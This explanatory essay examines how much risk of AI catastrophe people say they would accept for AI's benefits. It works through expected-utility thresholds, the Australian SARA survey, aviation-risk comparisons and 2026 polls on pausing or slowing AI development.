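# How Much Catastrophe Risk Would People Accept in Exchange for the Benefits of AI?

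## What does it mean to accept a risk of AI catastrophe?

Advanced AI could make people much richer and healthier, but it could also cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity. Human extinction is the extreme case. Economists, psychologists and pollsters have tried to find out how large a risk of catastrophe individuals would accept in exchange for the benefits. They draw on older research on hazards such as nuclear power and air pollution, and on newer research on transformative AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Predictions of its effects range from extreme abundance to human extinction.

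### The choice and its threshold

Suppose a person can choose whether the world develops advanced AI. If it does, a catastrophe happens with probability p, and otherwise everyone gets a stated package of benefits. If it doesn't, life goes on as it is. Most people would presumably take the gamble if p were one in a billion and the benefits were large, but very few would if p were 90%. A person's acceptance threshold is the value of p, somewhere in between, at which they find the two options equally good.

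Expected utility theory, the standard account in economics of choice under risk, gives a formula for it. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, which measures how good the person considers that outcome to be. U_benefit is the utility of the world with the AI package, U_status quo that of the world as it is, and U_catastrophe that of the world after the disaster. The gamble is worth the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

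```
(1 − p) × U_benefit + p × U_catastrophe
```

The person accepts as long as this average is higher than U_status quo. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold, p*:

```
p* = (U_benefit − U_status quo) / (U_benefit − U_catastrophe)
```

The numerator is what the person gains if all goes well, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

For example, suppose the catastrophe has a value of 0 and the status quo has a value of 1. If a person values the benefit state at 1.1, the threshold is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. The threshold is 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1%, if they value it at 1.01, and 1 / 2, or 50%, if they value it at 2.

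The 0 and the 1 are conventions, like the zero of the Celsius scale, and other choices would give the same thresholds. But the 1.1 is a substantive claim that, for this person, getting the AI package would improve on present life by a tenth as much as present life improves on catastrophe. Hardly anyone has had reason to make that comparison, yet it alone determines whether the threshold is 9% or 1%. Some economists estimate the utilities from models of income and mortality instead of asking people.

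The threshold also depends on how bad a person thinks extinction would be. Someone who cares about the loss of future generations as well as their own death may rate extinction much lower than someone who cares only about themselves. If catastrophe is rated −1 instead of 0 and the benefit stays at 1.1, the threshold drops from 9% to just under 5%. At −10, it is 0.9%. An answer of 0% could come from someone who thinks extinction is so bad that no benefit could justify any risk of it, someone who thinks the AI package is no better than present life, or someone who objects to the question, which survey researchers call a protest response.

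### The threshold and the perceived probability

A threshold is the highest risk of catastrophe a person would accept, which is separate from how likely that person thinks the catastrophe is. This perceived probability is usually called p(doom), and Growiec and Prettner note that people who quote such figures typically mean the probability of human extinction within the 21st century. A person who follows the formula favours going ahead if the perceived probability is lower than the threshold, and opposes it otherwise.

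Two people can both oppose AI development while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk is acceptable. One might accept a 5% chance of catastrophe but believe the actual chance is 20%, while the other might believe it is 1% but accept no more than 0.5%. Most opinion research measures how likely people think a catastrophe is, or how much they worry about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but not what chance of it, if any, they would accept.

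In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, called this threshold the "Faust parameter", after the legendary scholar who traded his soul for knowledge. He defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". On the scale above, where catastrophe is 0 and the present is 1, a 2% threshold implies that a world with all the answers is worth about 1.02.

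One reader objected that this was inconsistent. The reader could not see how anyone could reasonably put the probability of doom below 30%, and thought that someone who would accept only 2% should therefore want AI stopped. Comparing the risk a person would accept with the risk they expect is the right way to use a threshold, but the Faust parameter covers only the risk a person would accept in exchange for knowledge. Someone who also expects cures and wealth from AI could consistently accept more than 2% for all three benefits together.

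Other readers took the 0.02 for Aaronson's estimate of the danger, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was "merely" 2%. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson answered that he had never said so, but then put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at around 2%. The match with his threshold seems to be a coincidence, and the new figure depended heavily on its wording. Even before AI came along, he had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century far above 2%. He also thought the AI race about as likely, perhaps likelier, to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing with extreme caution. His Faust parameter leaves out the benefit of rescue from other disasters, so his support for AI research does not follow from comparing the two 2% figures.

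In practice, beliefs about a risk and tolerance for it are hard to separate, because people's beliefs shape their values, and their values shape which facts they look for. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concluded that debates become much clearer when people try to keep facts and values apart, but that a complete separation is often impossible. A respondent who dislikes AI may both overrate its danger and demand more in return for accepting it. To find the threshold of acceptable risk, researchers therefore have to give respondents a probability of catastrophe or measure belief and tolerance separately.

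### Why behaviour reveals so little

Economists generally trust what people do more than what they say, and for ordinary dangers they have plenty of behaviour to study. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), points out that people who buy safety options for a car show what they will pay to lower their risk of dying in a crash, and people who buy smoke detectors do the same for fire. Wage studies measure how much extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs.

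A purchase can show that someone accepts a risk only if it changes the buyer's own risk. Individuals cannot choose their own level of a risk that falls on everyone. Extinction would also kill people who refuse every AI product, and talking to a chatbot all day adds nothing noticeable to the user's own danger. Aaronson mentions that a hundred million people had signed up to use ChatGPT by February 2023. They showed that they wanted to try it, but they did not accept any probability of catastrophe by signing up, because staying away would not have lowered it.

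Companies' behaviour is also a poor guide to how much risk people accept. Growiec and Prettner argue that a firm that would rather keep human judgment in its decisions may have to give it up, because competitors willing to do without it will undercut the firm. If so, adoption would be rapid even if everyone involved preferred a slower pace.

Political donations come closer to buying safety, since the donor gives up money to lower a risk everyone shares. But a single donation barely changes the risk, and people who give nothing get the same protection. Someone who cares a great deal about the risk may still leave donating to others, so a small total in donations would not show that people tolerate a high risk.

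### Asking instead: stated preferences and the value of a life

The remaining option is to ask people for their stated preferences, which researchers infer from survey answers rather than from purchases or other conduct. A survey can ask for the highest probability of catastrophe that respondents would accept. It can also show different probabilities to different respondents and ask each whether they would accept the one shown. If, say, 60% accept a 1% risk and 30% accept a 5% risk, then about 30% of people have thresholds between those two figures. A third method, contingent valuation, describes a change in risk and asks how much money respondents would pay for it or require as compensation.

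The standard unit for valuing risks to life in money is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. In EPA's example, 100,000 people each say how much they would pay to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. That cut would prevent one expected death across the group, and the group would pay 100,000 × $100 for it, so the VSL is $10 million. Nobody in the example puts a price on a particular person's life or on their own certain death. The US Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

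Most of the evidence behind such official values comes from behaviour. EPA based the estimate in its longstanding guidance on 26 studies, of which 21 measured wages for risky work and five used surveys of stated preferences. For AI catastrophe, nearly all the evidence has to come from surveys, with little behaviour to check it against.

VSL is also hard to apply to catastrophe because the risk is so much larger. The regulations that EPA evaluates change people's risk of death by up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 10% chance of catastrophe is a hundred times that. At the rate in the example, avoiding a 10% risk of death would cost each person $1 million. Most people do not have that much, so the rate cannot hold for risks that large. VSL also describes a death after which the rest of the world carries on. EPA reports that people will often pay more to reduce a risk if doing so protects others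 as well, which suggests that figures based on private risks would leave out part of what people care about in a shared risk.

Surveys also have a weakness, which is especially serious for questions about extinction by AI. Fischhoff and colleagues observed that people may have no settled preferences about new and complex hazards, and that the values they then express can depend on passing influences, including subtle features of the wording.

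### What a question has to specify

Fischhoff and colleagues also concluded that no all-purpose number for "acceptable risk" exists. Accepting a risk means choosing one option over others, so how much risk is acceptable depends on the options available. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, also argued against judging any risk apart from the benefits of the technology that brings it. A question about AI therefore has to state which catastrophe it means, over what period, which benefits would come in exchange, who would receive them, what would happen if the risk were refused, and whether respondents are choosing for themselves or for humanity.

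The risk a person would accept depends on the outcome and the period in question. As Growiec and Prettner use the term, existential risk includes futures in which humans survive but remain permanently in a drastically worse condition. A person might accept different odds of that than of extinction, or of an event that kills a tenth of the population. The period matters because risk accumulates. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that 272 AI experts surveyed put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI at 10% or more over the next five years. They were rating 24 categories of risk, so their figure is not a p(doom) in the usual sense. If a 10% risk recurred in every five-year period, it would add up to 34% over twenty years. Someone who says "I would accept 10%" without giving a period could mean 10% in total or 10% every five years.

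Benefits vary just as widely. The benefit Aaronson considered was knowledge. Growiec and Prettner consider economic growth that could approach 20 to 30% a year, and at 20% an economy doubles in under four years. Respondents will value this growth much less if they expect the gains to go to the owners of the machines. If a survey doesn't specify how the gains are distributed, respondents may each assume a different distribution.

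Questions leave the alternative vague more often than any other item, yet it can change the answer as much as the benefits do. For example, the person who values the AI package at 1.1 and the status quo at 1 has a threshold of 9%. But the world might also be able to wait a decade and then develop the same AI at a 2% risk. If the delay itself were a loss of 0.02 to this person, waiting would be worth 0.98 × 1.1 − 0.02, or about 1.06. The highest risk worth taking today would then fall to about 4%, even though the person's values had not changed.

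The status quo can also look worse once ordinary deaths are counted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and Russian roulette, and compares it instead to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary mortality. The paper notes that 170,000 people die every day (quoted by the mathematician Olle Häggström), or about 62 million a year. If AI could prevent most of those deaths, the status quo is a poor option for anyone now alive, and Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

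That result depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist. In a note to a version posted online, he says that he set aside the impersonal perspective, which would aim to minimise existential risk. Growiec and Prettner give the decision to a hypothetical benevolent planner acting for humankind, who may prefer to forgo transformative AI if the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero. A survey respondent could take either perspective. An 80-year-old woman with an incurable illness might accept a one-in-three risk of death for a chance at a cure if only she were in danger, but refuse a one-in-a-hundred risk on behalf of her grandchildren.

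## What do people say when offered AI benefits at a stated chance of catastrophe?

Very few surveys have asked people to make this choice directly. The most informative is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, in which University of Queensland researchers questioned 933 Australians. Its technical report is dated 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Two months later, the psychologist Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, summarised the main results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

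Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty percent supported a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Ninety-four percent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

With 933 respondents, random sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way, so "half" could mean anything from 47% to 53%. The Conversation's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* reports that the previous round of the survey, in early 2024, had a nationally representative sample of 1,141 adults. The researchers recruited that sample from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and state, and adjusted the results to match the census. If they did the same in 2025, the respondents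 should resemble the Australian population on those points, though people who join survey panels may differ from others in ways that a census doesn't record.

### The 1% offer

If catastrophe is worth 0 and present life is worth 1, someone who refuses the package at a 1% risk of catastrophe values it at less than 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01. That seems low for 20 extra years of life, since a 1% chance of losing the next 40 years shortens life expectancy by less than half a year. People who refused must have either cared about more than their own life expectancy or doubted some part of the offer.

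If the other half of the sample accepted, the median acceptance threshold for this package is about 1%, but some of them may have been unsure. Noetel gives no figures for any other probability, so the people who refused could have thresholds anywhere between 0 and 1%, and those who accepted could have thresholds of 1%, 10% or more.

It also matters what respondents took "catastrophe" to mean. Noetel gives examples, writing that AI could enable or even create biological weapons, nuclear strikes or threats nobody has considered yet. One respondent may have imagined a million deaths and another the end of humanity. Experts' definitions differ just as much. The panel of 272 experts behind the University of Queensland's other recent study defined a catastrophe as more than one million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to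 IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A single bad hurricane can cost US$100 billion, and someone who would refuse a 1% risk of extinction might accept a 1% risk of losses on that scale.

### The delay

The delay question offers a choice between two ways of getting AI. Let B be the value of the world with AI, with catastrophe at 0 as before, and let D be what the respondent loses by waiting ten years for the benefits:

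```
Going ahead now:     0.95 × B
Waiting ten years:   0.995 × B − D
```

Waiting is better if D is less than 0.045 × B. So the 80% who supported the delay consider ten years of lost benefits less important than a 4.5-percentage-point reduction in risk.

Someone can support the delay and still have a high threshold. The person with the 9% threshold, who values the AI package at 1.1, would take a 5% risk rather than never have AI, but would still prefer this delay if they lost only 0.02 by waiting. The 80% probably includes many people like this, so the result doesn't show that 80% of Australians find a 5% risk unacceptable.

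The answers about a 50-year delay are more informative about thresholds, at least for older respondents. A 60-year-old will almost certainly die before the delay ends, so if they care only about their own life, supporting it means giving up the benefits of AI to avoid the risk of catastrophe. If going ahead now carries a 5% risk, as in the ten-year question, they should support the delay only if their threshold is below 5%. People who care about their grandchildren could support it with a higher threshold, since the grandchildren would get the benefits later at a lower risk.

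At the current rate, about 620 million people would die of ordinary causes during a ten-year delay. With a world population of eight billion, cutting the risk of extinction by 4.5 percentage points saves 360 million lives on average. If AI could prevent most deaths from disease and old age, as Bostrom supposes, the delay would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it prevented. The 80% presumably don't expect that much from AI, or they think extinction would be bad for reasons beyond the number of deaths. They may also never have thought about this tradeoff.

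The length of a delay seems to affect support less than one would expect. In the 2024 round, two-thirds of Australians supported a six-month pause to let regulators catch up, a smaller share than supported the ten-year delay in 2025. The 2025 question described a delay that would cut the risk tenfold, which probably explains some of the difference. But support for delay may also have grown between the two surveys, and some respondents may have approved of caution without weighing what they would lose by waiting ten years.

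### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel writes that experts assess the risk of AI as at least 4,000 times higher than that of commercial aviation, and that AI experts put it at 30,000 times higher. He gives a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths per year for aviation, and a 2% to 12% risk of catastrophe by 2100 for AI. These figures are per flight, per year and over roughly 75 years, so comparing them requires a common unit.

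His article does not include the calculation, but expected deaths per year reproduce both multiples. The 2% and 12% match the results of a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, held in 2022. Forecasters with strong track records put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and the chance of extinction at 0.38%. AI experts in the tournament gave 12% and 3%. Counting 800 million deaths for a catastrophe and eight billion for extinction gives:

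```
Forecasters:  (2.13% × 800 million + 0.38% × 8 billion) / 75 ≈ 630,000 deaths a year
AI experts:   (12% × 800 million + 3% × 8 billion) / 75 ≈ 4.5 million deaths a year
```

Dividing by aviation's 150 deaths gives ratios of about 4,200 and 30,000. The lower ratio corresponds to 1,700 deaths a day, which is consistent with Noetel's comparison to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The sum counts extinction twice, because extinction also counts as killing a tenth of humanity, but this barely changes the result.

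Other units give very different multiples. The table below shows four comparisons between aviation and just the 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100.

| Risk from AI | Risk from aviation | AI risk ÷ aviation risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance that the catastrophe happens by 2100 | 1 in 30 million chance of dying on one flight | 600,000 |
| 213,000 expected deaths a year worldwide | 150 deaths a year worldwide | 1,400 |
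| 1 in 37,500 chance that a given person dies of it in a year | 1 in 30 million chance of dying on one flight | 800 |
| 1 in 37,500 chance that a given person dies of it in a year | 1 in 3 million chance of dying in a year with ten flights | 80 |

The multiple also depends on the definition of catastrophe. Under the 272 experts' definition, an event that kills just over a million people qualifies. A 10% chance of that within five years comes to 20,000 expected deaths a year, about 130 times the figure for aviation. This multiple is smaller than 1,400, even though the probability is five times higher than in the table and the period far shorter, because the catastrophe kills far fewer people.

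AI is much riskier than flying on all of these measures, so Noetel's general point holds for anyone who believes the forecasts. But the 4,000 figure relies on opinions about an event that has never happened, whereas aviation's death rate comes from counting crashes.

Taken literally, the aviation standard would also be extremely strict. At 150 deaths a year, flying would kill about 11,000 people by 2100. For AI to cause no more expected deaths than that, the chance of extinction would have to be below 1 in 700,000. Yet perhaps half of the same respondents would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for a stable climate and longer lives. If so, at least 44% of the sample gave both answers. A likely explanation is that the question about the aviation standard offered no benefits to weigh against the risk. And since few people know how often planes crash, respondents may have meant only that AI should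 be very safe and strictly regulated. Their answer is therefore poor evidence of how much risk they would accept.

Noetel also concludes that even the lowest expert estimate, 2%, far exceeds what the public will tolerate. That follows only for the half who refused 1%, since the rest may have accepted 2%.

### Other direct questions

Visitors to the website *Should we build ASI* vote on whether to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), given a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that every human dies. In the utopia, all diseases are cured, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today. In the scenario, experts are confident that these outcomes are possible, and the world builds ASI only if a majority votes yes.

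This version describes the two outcomes more clearly than most. The catastrophe is extinction, and the wealth would go to everyone. But voters might wonder whether a no would be final or whether the world could vote again once superintelligence was safer. A yes implies a threshold of at least 10%, and a no implies a lower one, which could be 9% or zero. People who seek out such a website are also unlikely to resemble the general public.

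In an informal online poll, effective altruists, a community that takes extinction risk unusually seriously, gave the lowest probability of doom at which developing artificial general intelligence would be unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, which matches the Australian result and is close to Aaronson's 2%. But the question drew only five to seven answers, and one participant said 80%, so the result is only anecdotal.

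Surveys of AI researchers have mostly measured how likely they think catastrophe is, rather than how much risk they would accept. In 2023, researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Before the event, which was held at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, probably partly because worried people were more likely to attend. An Australian who would refuse a 1% risk of either outcome, and who trusted the median researcher's estimate, would have to oppose going ahead.

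Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a survey of AI researchers because she generally doesn't answer strangers' requests for extra work. She suspects that people keen to have their voices heard are more likely to take part. If so, voluntary polls about AI may overrepresent both very cautious and very enthusiastic people.

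### What a refusal can mean

A respondent who turns down a 1% risk may have a very low threshold but still accept a risk of one in a million. Others may give the same answer because they think nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives, believe the true risk must be higher than 1%, or doubt that AI would solve climate change. An answer is evidence about someone's threshold for that offer only if they took the stated risk and benefits at face value.

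Distrust could account for many of the Australian refusals. Noetel reports that only 23% of respondents trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much. Someone who refused because they assumed the stated 1% risk was really 10% would still be counted as refusing 1%, although they might accept a 1% risk if they believed the source of the estimate.

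Economists first had to deal with such answers when they asked people what they would pay for cleaner air or unspoiled wilderness. Some respondents said they would pay nothing because the polluter should pay. They valued clean air but objected to paying for it themselves, so their zero was a protest response rather than a valuation. In the poll among effective altruists, one reader protested that choosing an acceptable probability of doom meant choosing what share of the world's population one was willing to kill in expectation, and that no benefit could make this moral. The poll's author asked in response about the billions of people who might die without advanced AI.

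The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied why people object to what he calls taboo trade-offs, which exchange something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues had participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for an operation to save a boy's life or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. But when the choice was between the lives of two children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they thought better of him for taking his time.

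This suggests that some people refuse a risk of catastrophe because even weighing it against a benefit seems wrong to them, and that the benefits on offer affect how many refuse. The Australian offer set lives against longer lives and a stable climate, which is closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one. If Tetlock's account applies to AI, an offer of economic growth alone should produce more refusals, even from people who would value the growth highly.

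Follow-up questions can separate these reasons. The simplest approach is to repeat the question at lower risks, from 1% to one in 10,000 and then one in a million. If a person accepts at some point, their threshold lies between that risk and the last one they refused. A person who refuses every time may hold a moral rule. However, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that people who call a value untradeable often make exceptions when the harm is small or improbable enough.

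A researcher can test whether respondents object to risking other people's lives by offering the same 1% risk and the same extra years to the respondent alone. Someone who accepts for themselves but refuses for humanity objects to imposing the risk on others. To test whether respondents distrust the stated risk, the researcher can ask what probability they had in mind when answering, or repeat the offer with an estimate from an organisation they trust. To test whether they doubt the benefits, the researcher can ask how likely they think the benefits are to arrive and reach people like them.

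Researchers also need to ask these questions of people who accept the risk. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is science fiction can agree to a 1% risk without feeling they have accepted any danger, so researchers learn as little about their threshold from that answer as from a distrustful person's refusal. If researchers check only the refusals for invalid answers, they will overestimate the public's tolerance for risk.

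### How refusals change the average

Suppose 100 people state the highest risk they would accept. Forty refuse any risk, 15 would accept 0.1%, 20 would accept 1%, 15 would accept 5%, and 10 would accept 20%. The average depends on how the researcher treats the 40 refusals.

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Median threshold | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 40 as 0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Count 20 as 0% and drop 20 as protests | 1% | 3.7% |
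| Drop all 40 | 1% | 4.9% |

Dropping the refusals multiplies the median by ten but less than doubles the mean. However, the ten people who would accept 20% account for two-thirds of the mean in every row, while the median doesn't depend on how high their answers are. But if more than half of the respondents refuse and the researcher counts them all as 0%, the median is zero whatever the others answer.

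How to count people who refused depends on why they refused. Someone with a moral rule against gambling with humanity's survival should count as 0%, because that is their actual position on a risk that everyone shares. Someone who didn't believe the stated 1% answered a different question, so there is a case for leaving them out. But that assumes they would otherwise have answered like everyone else, and people who distrust AI companies may well be more cautious in general. Asking them again with an estimate they believe would be better.

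The same choice affects the Australian result. If half of the respondents accepted the 1% risk and 20% refused only because they distrusted the figure, excluding that 20% would raise the share who accept from 50% to 63%. The median threshold would then be above 1% instead of close to it.

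## What do polls on pausing or slowing AI show about risk tolerance?

Pollsters have asked many more people whether AI development should slow down than what chance of catastrophe they would accept. In four national polls in September 2026, they asked American adults some form of the slowdown question. Earlier that month, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

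CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the network's poll with the firm YouGov. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports polling by AP-NORC, a centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The Reuters/Ipsos figures below come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The figures from the firm Public First, which polled for Politico, come from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

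| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Whether to pause AI development or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Whether AI development should slow down or stop | Most want it to slow down, very few want it to stop |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
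| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | 64% too quickly, about 25% right pace, 8% too slowly |

### Why the figures differ

Sampling error can't explain the gap between 48% and 64%, since each poll has a margin of about three percentage points or less. The gap more likely arose because the pollsters asked about different things.

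People who say AI is developing too fast mean it is faster than they would like, but they don't have to support any remedy. Slowing down is a remedy that lets progress continue, while a pause stops work on more powerful systems altogether. As one would expect, agreement falls as the position gets more drastic, from 64% who say AI is developing too fast to 55% who support slowing it down and 48% who support a pause. The CBS result also fits this pattern.

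Politico's question also gave respondents a reason to continue AI development. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, one option was that AI is already advanced enough and further development needs a pause to reduce the risks. The other was to continue because more powerful models would bring humanity significant benefits. Mentioning the benefits may have reduced support for a pause. The first option also combines two opinions, so neither option fits someone who wants a pause to make AI safe but doesn't think it is advanced enough, for example because they want much better medical AI.

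Leaving out undecided respondents widens the gap between the Reuters/Ipsos and Politico polls. About 32% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample gave no view. Among the rest, 81% thought a slowdown would be good, whereas 61% of those who took a side in Politico's poll chose the pause.

Two polls on the pace of AI agree closely once "not sure" answers are excluded. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people in March about the current pace, and 57% said it was too fast, 26% said it was right, 2% said it was too slow and 15% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, 67% said too fast. The Associated Press's story on the AP-NORC poll, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, reports 64% for too fast, 27% for right and 8% for too slow, so almost everyone picked one of those three answers.

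Other polls on pace gave lower figures. Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reports that 44% of Americans told Public First in April that AI was developing too quickly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers a mid-September poll in which half of voters said it was moving too fast. The share of people who hold this view is unlikely to have fallen 13 points between March and April and then risen 20 by late September. Differences between pollsters more plausibly explain the gaps, so only repeated questions from the same pollster are good evidence of a trend. A slight majority also told Quinnipiac University Poll in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but that question measures something different, since people delighted by the progress could say the same.

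Mentioning foreign rivals changes the choice again. CBS News reports that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China, and gives this as one reason so few want to stop. A person can want both to stay ahead and to develop AI safely, but when Reuters/Ipsos asked which was more important, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In Politico's poll, though, nearly half of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said the US should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

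### Other countries, and the trend since 2023

Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of the US, Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Spain the same questions. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK, and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue. Dnews' *Ο φόβος για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη σαρώνει τον πλανήτη*, a Greek article on the results, reports that majorities in many of the countries would accept their country falling behind if AI development became safer and more responsible. So the American answers are not unusual among rich Western countries.

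Polls on pausing AI go back to the spring of 2023, when technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a halt to some AI research. YouGov asked Americans three versions of a question about this and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities repeated the question with 2,444 US adults, in more neutral words. One of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, while Rethink Priorities said only that "some" technology leaders had signed and added that others disagreed.

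Support was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. The researchers thought their more neutral wording might explain the lower support. However, one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition, and 60% were still in favour. The number of signatories or the difference in samples may have mattered more.

Three and a half years later, Politico's poll found nearly the same support, 48%, and somewhat more opposition, 31%. Unlike the 2023 poll, it offered no neutral answer, so some people who would have chosen one presumably picked a side. The two polls don't clearly show that support for a pause has changed.

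A better guide is Pew Research Center's (2026) long-running question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out. It has barely changed since, and was again 52% in June 2026. More recently, Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, though that could be chance because the margin of error was three points.

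Young people's views seem to have changed more than other people's. In 2023, the oldest Americans were the most supportive of a pause. By September 2026, people under 30 were more concerned about AI than people over 60, according to the Associated Press. Gallup (2026) also reports that attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years.

### What a wish to slow AI can establish

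Someone who wants AI to slow down presumably thinks a slower pace would prevent enough harm to outweigh the benefits of getting AI sooner, but that harm can be of any kind. Suppose two people both value the AI package at 1.1, on a scale where present life is 1 and catastrophe is 0, so both have an acceptance threshold of 9%. One thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12%, which makes going ahead worth 0.88 × 1.1, or about 0.97. The other sees no chance of catastrophe but expects to lose a job to AI, which lowers the value of going ahead by 0.15, to 0.95. Both would rather keep the world as it is, so a pollster would record the same answer for both.

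The answers don't give a number for the threshold either, because they depend on how likely each respondent thinks a catastrophe is. The Australian survey's delay question at least stated how long the delay would last and how much it would lower the risk, while respondents to the American polls had to guess both.

In Rethink Priorities' poll, only 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, but 51% supported a pause. So at least 29% of adults, more than half of the supporters, wanted a pause while thinking extinction less than moderately likely. Some of them may still have been worried about extinction, since even a slight chance of it could justify a pause. But that makes it harder to explain why the oldest group supported a pause the most, when older people were the least inclined to think extinction at all likely.

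Across the whole sample, people who worried more about AI, expected more harm from it or thought extinction more likely were more supportive of a pause. Those who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. So both fear of extinction and a general judgment of whether AI will be good or bad contribute to people's views on a pause.

Politico's polls of Trump voters also suggest that people treat a question about a pause as a question about whether AI is good overall. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 42% of them said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 42% said the reverse and 16% did not know. In September, 40% wanted to continue AI development, 44% wanted a pause and 16% did not know. The close match doesn't prove that the people who thought the risks were greater were the same people who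 wanted a pause.

Whether people expect AI to do more good than harm depends partly on how the question is worded. Early in 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm, and a few months later Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and had given respondents fewer levels of good and harm to choose from.

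Concern about jobs is probably one of the largest influences. Pew found in June that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. One respondent, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned *Terminator*. It might be hard to tell how much of his unease came from each, even by asking him directly.

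Some people who see a serious danger from AI don't choose a pause when asked. In Politico's US sample, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. These groups total 63%, but only 48% of the sample chose the pause, so at least 15% saw a moderate risk or worse and didn't choose it. This doesn't show that they accept the risk, because all of them could be among the 22% who didn't know whether they wanted a pause. And since the pollster attached no numbers to "moderate", one respondent may have meant 2% and another 30%.

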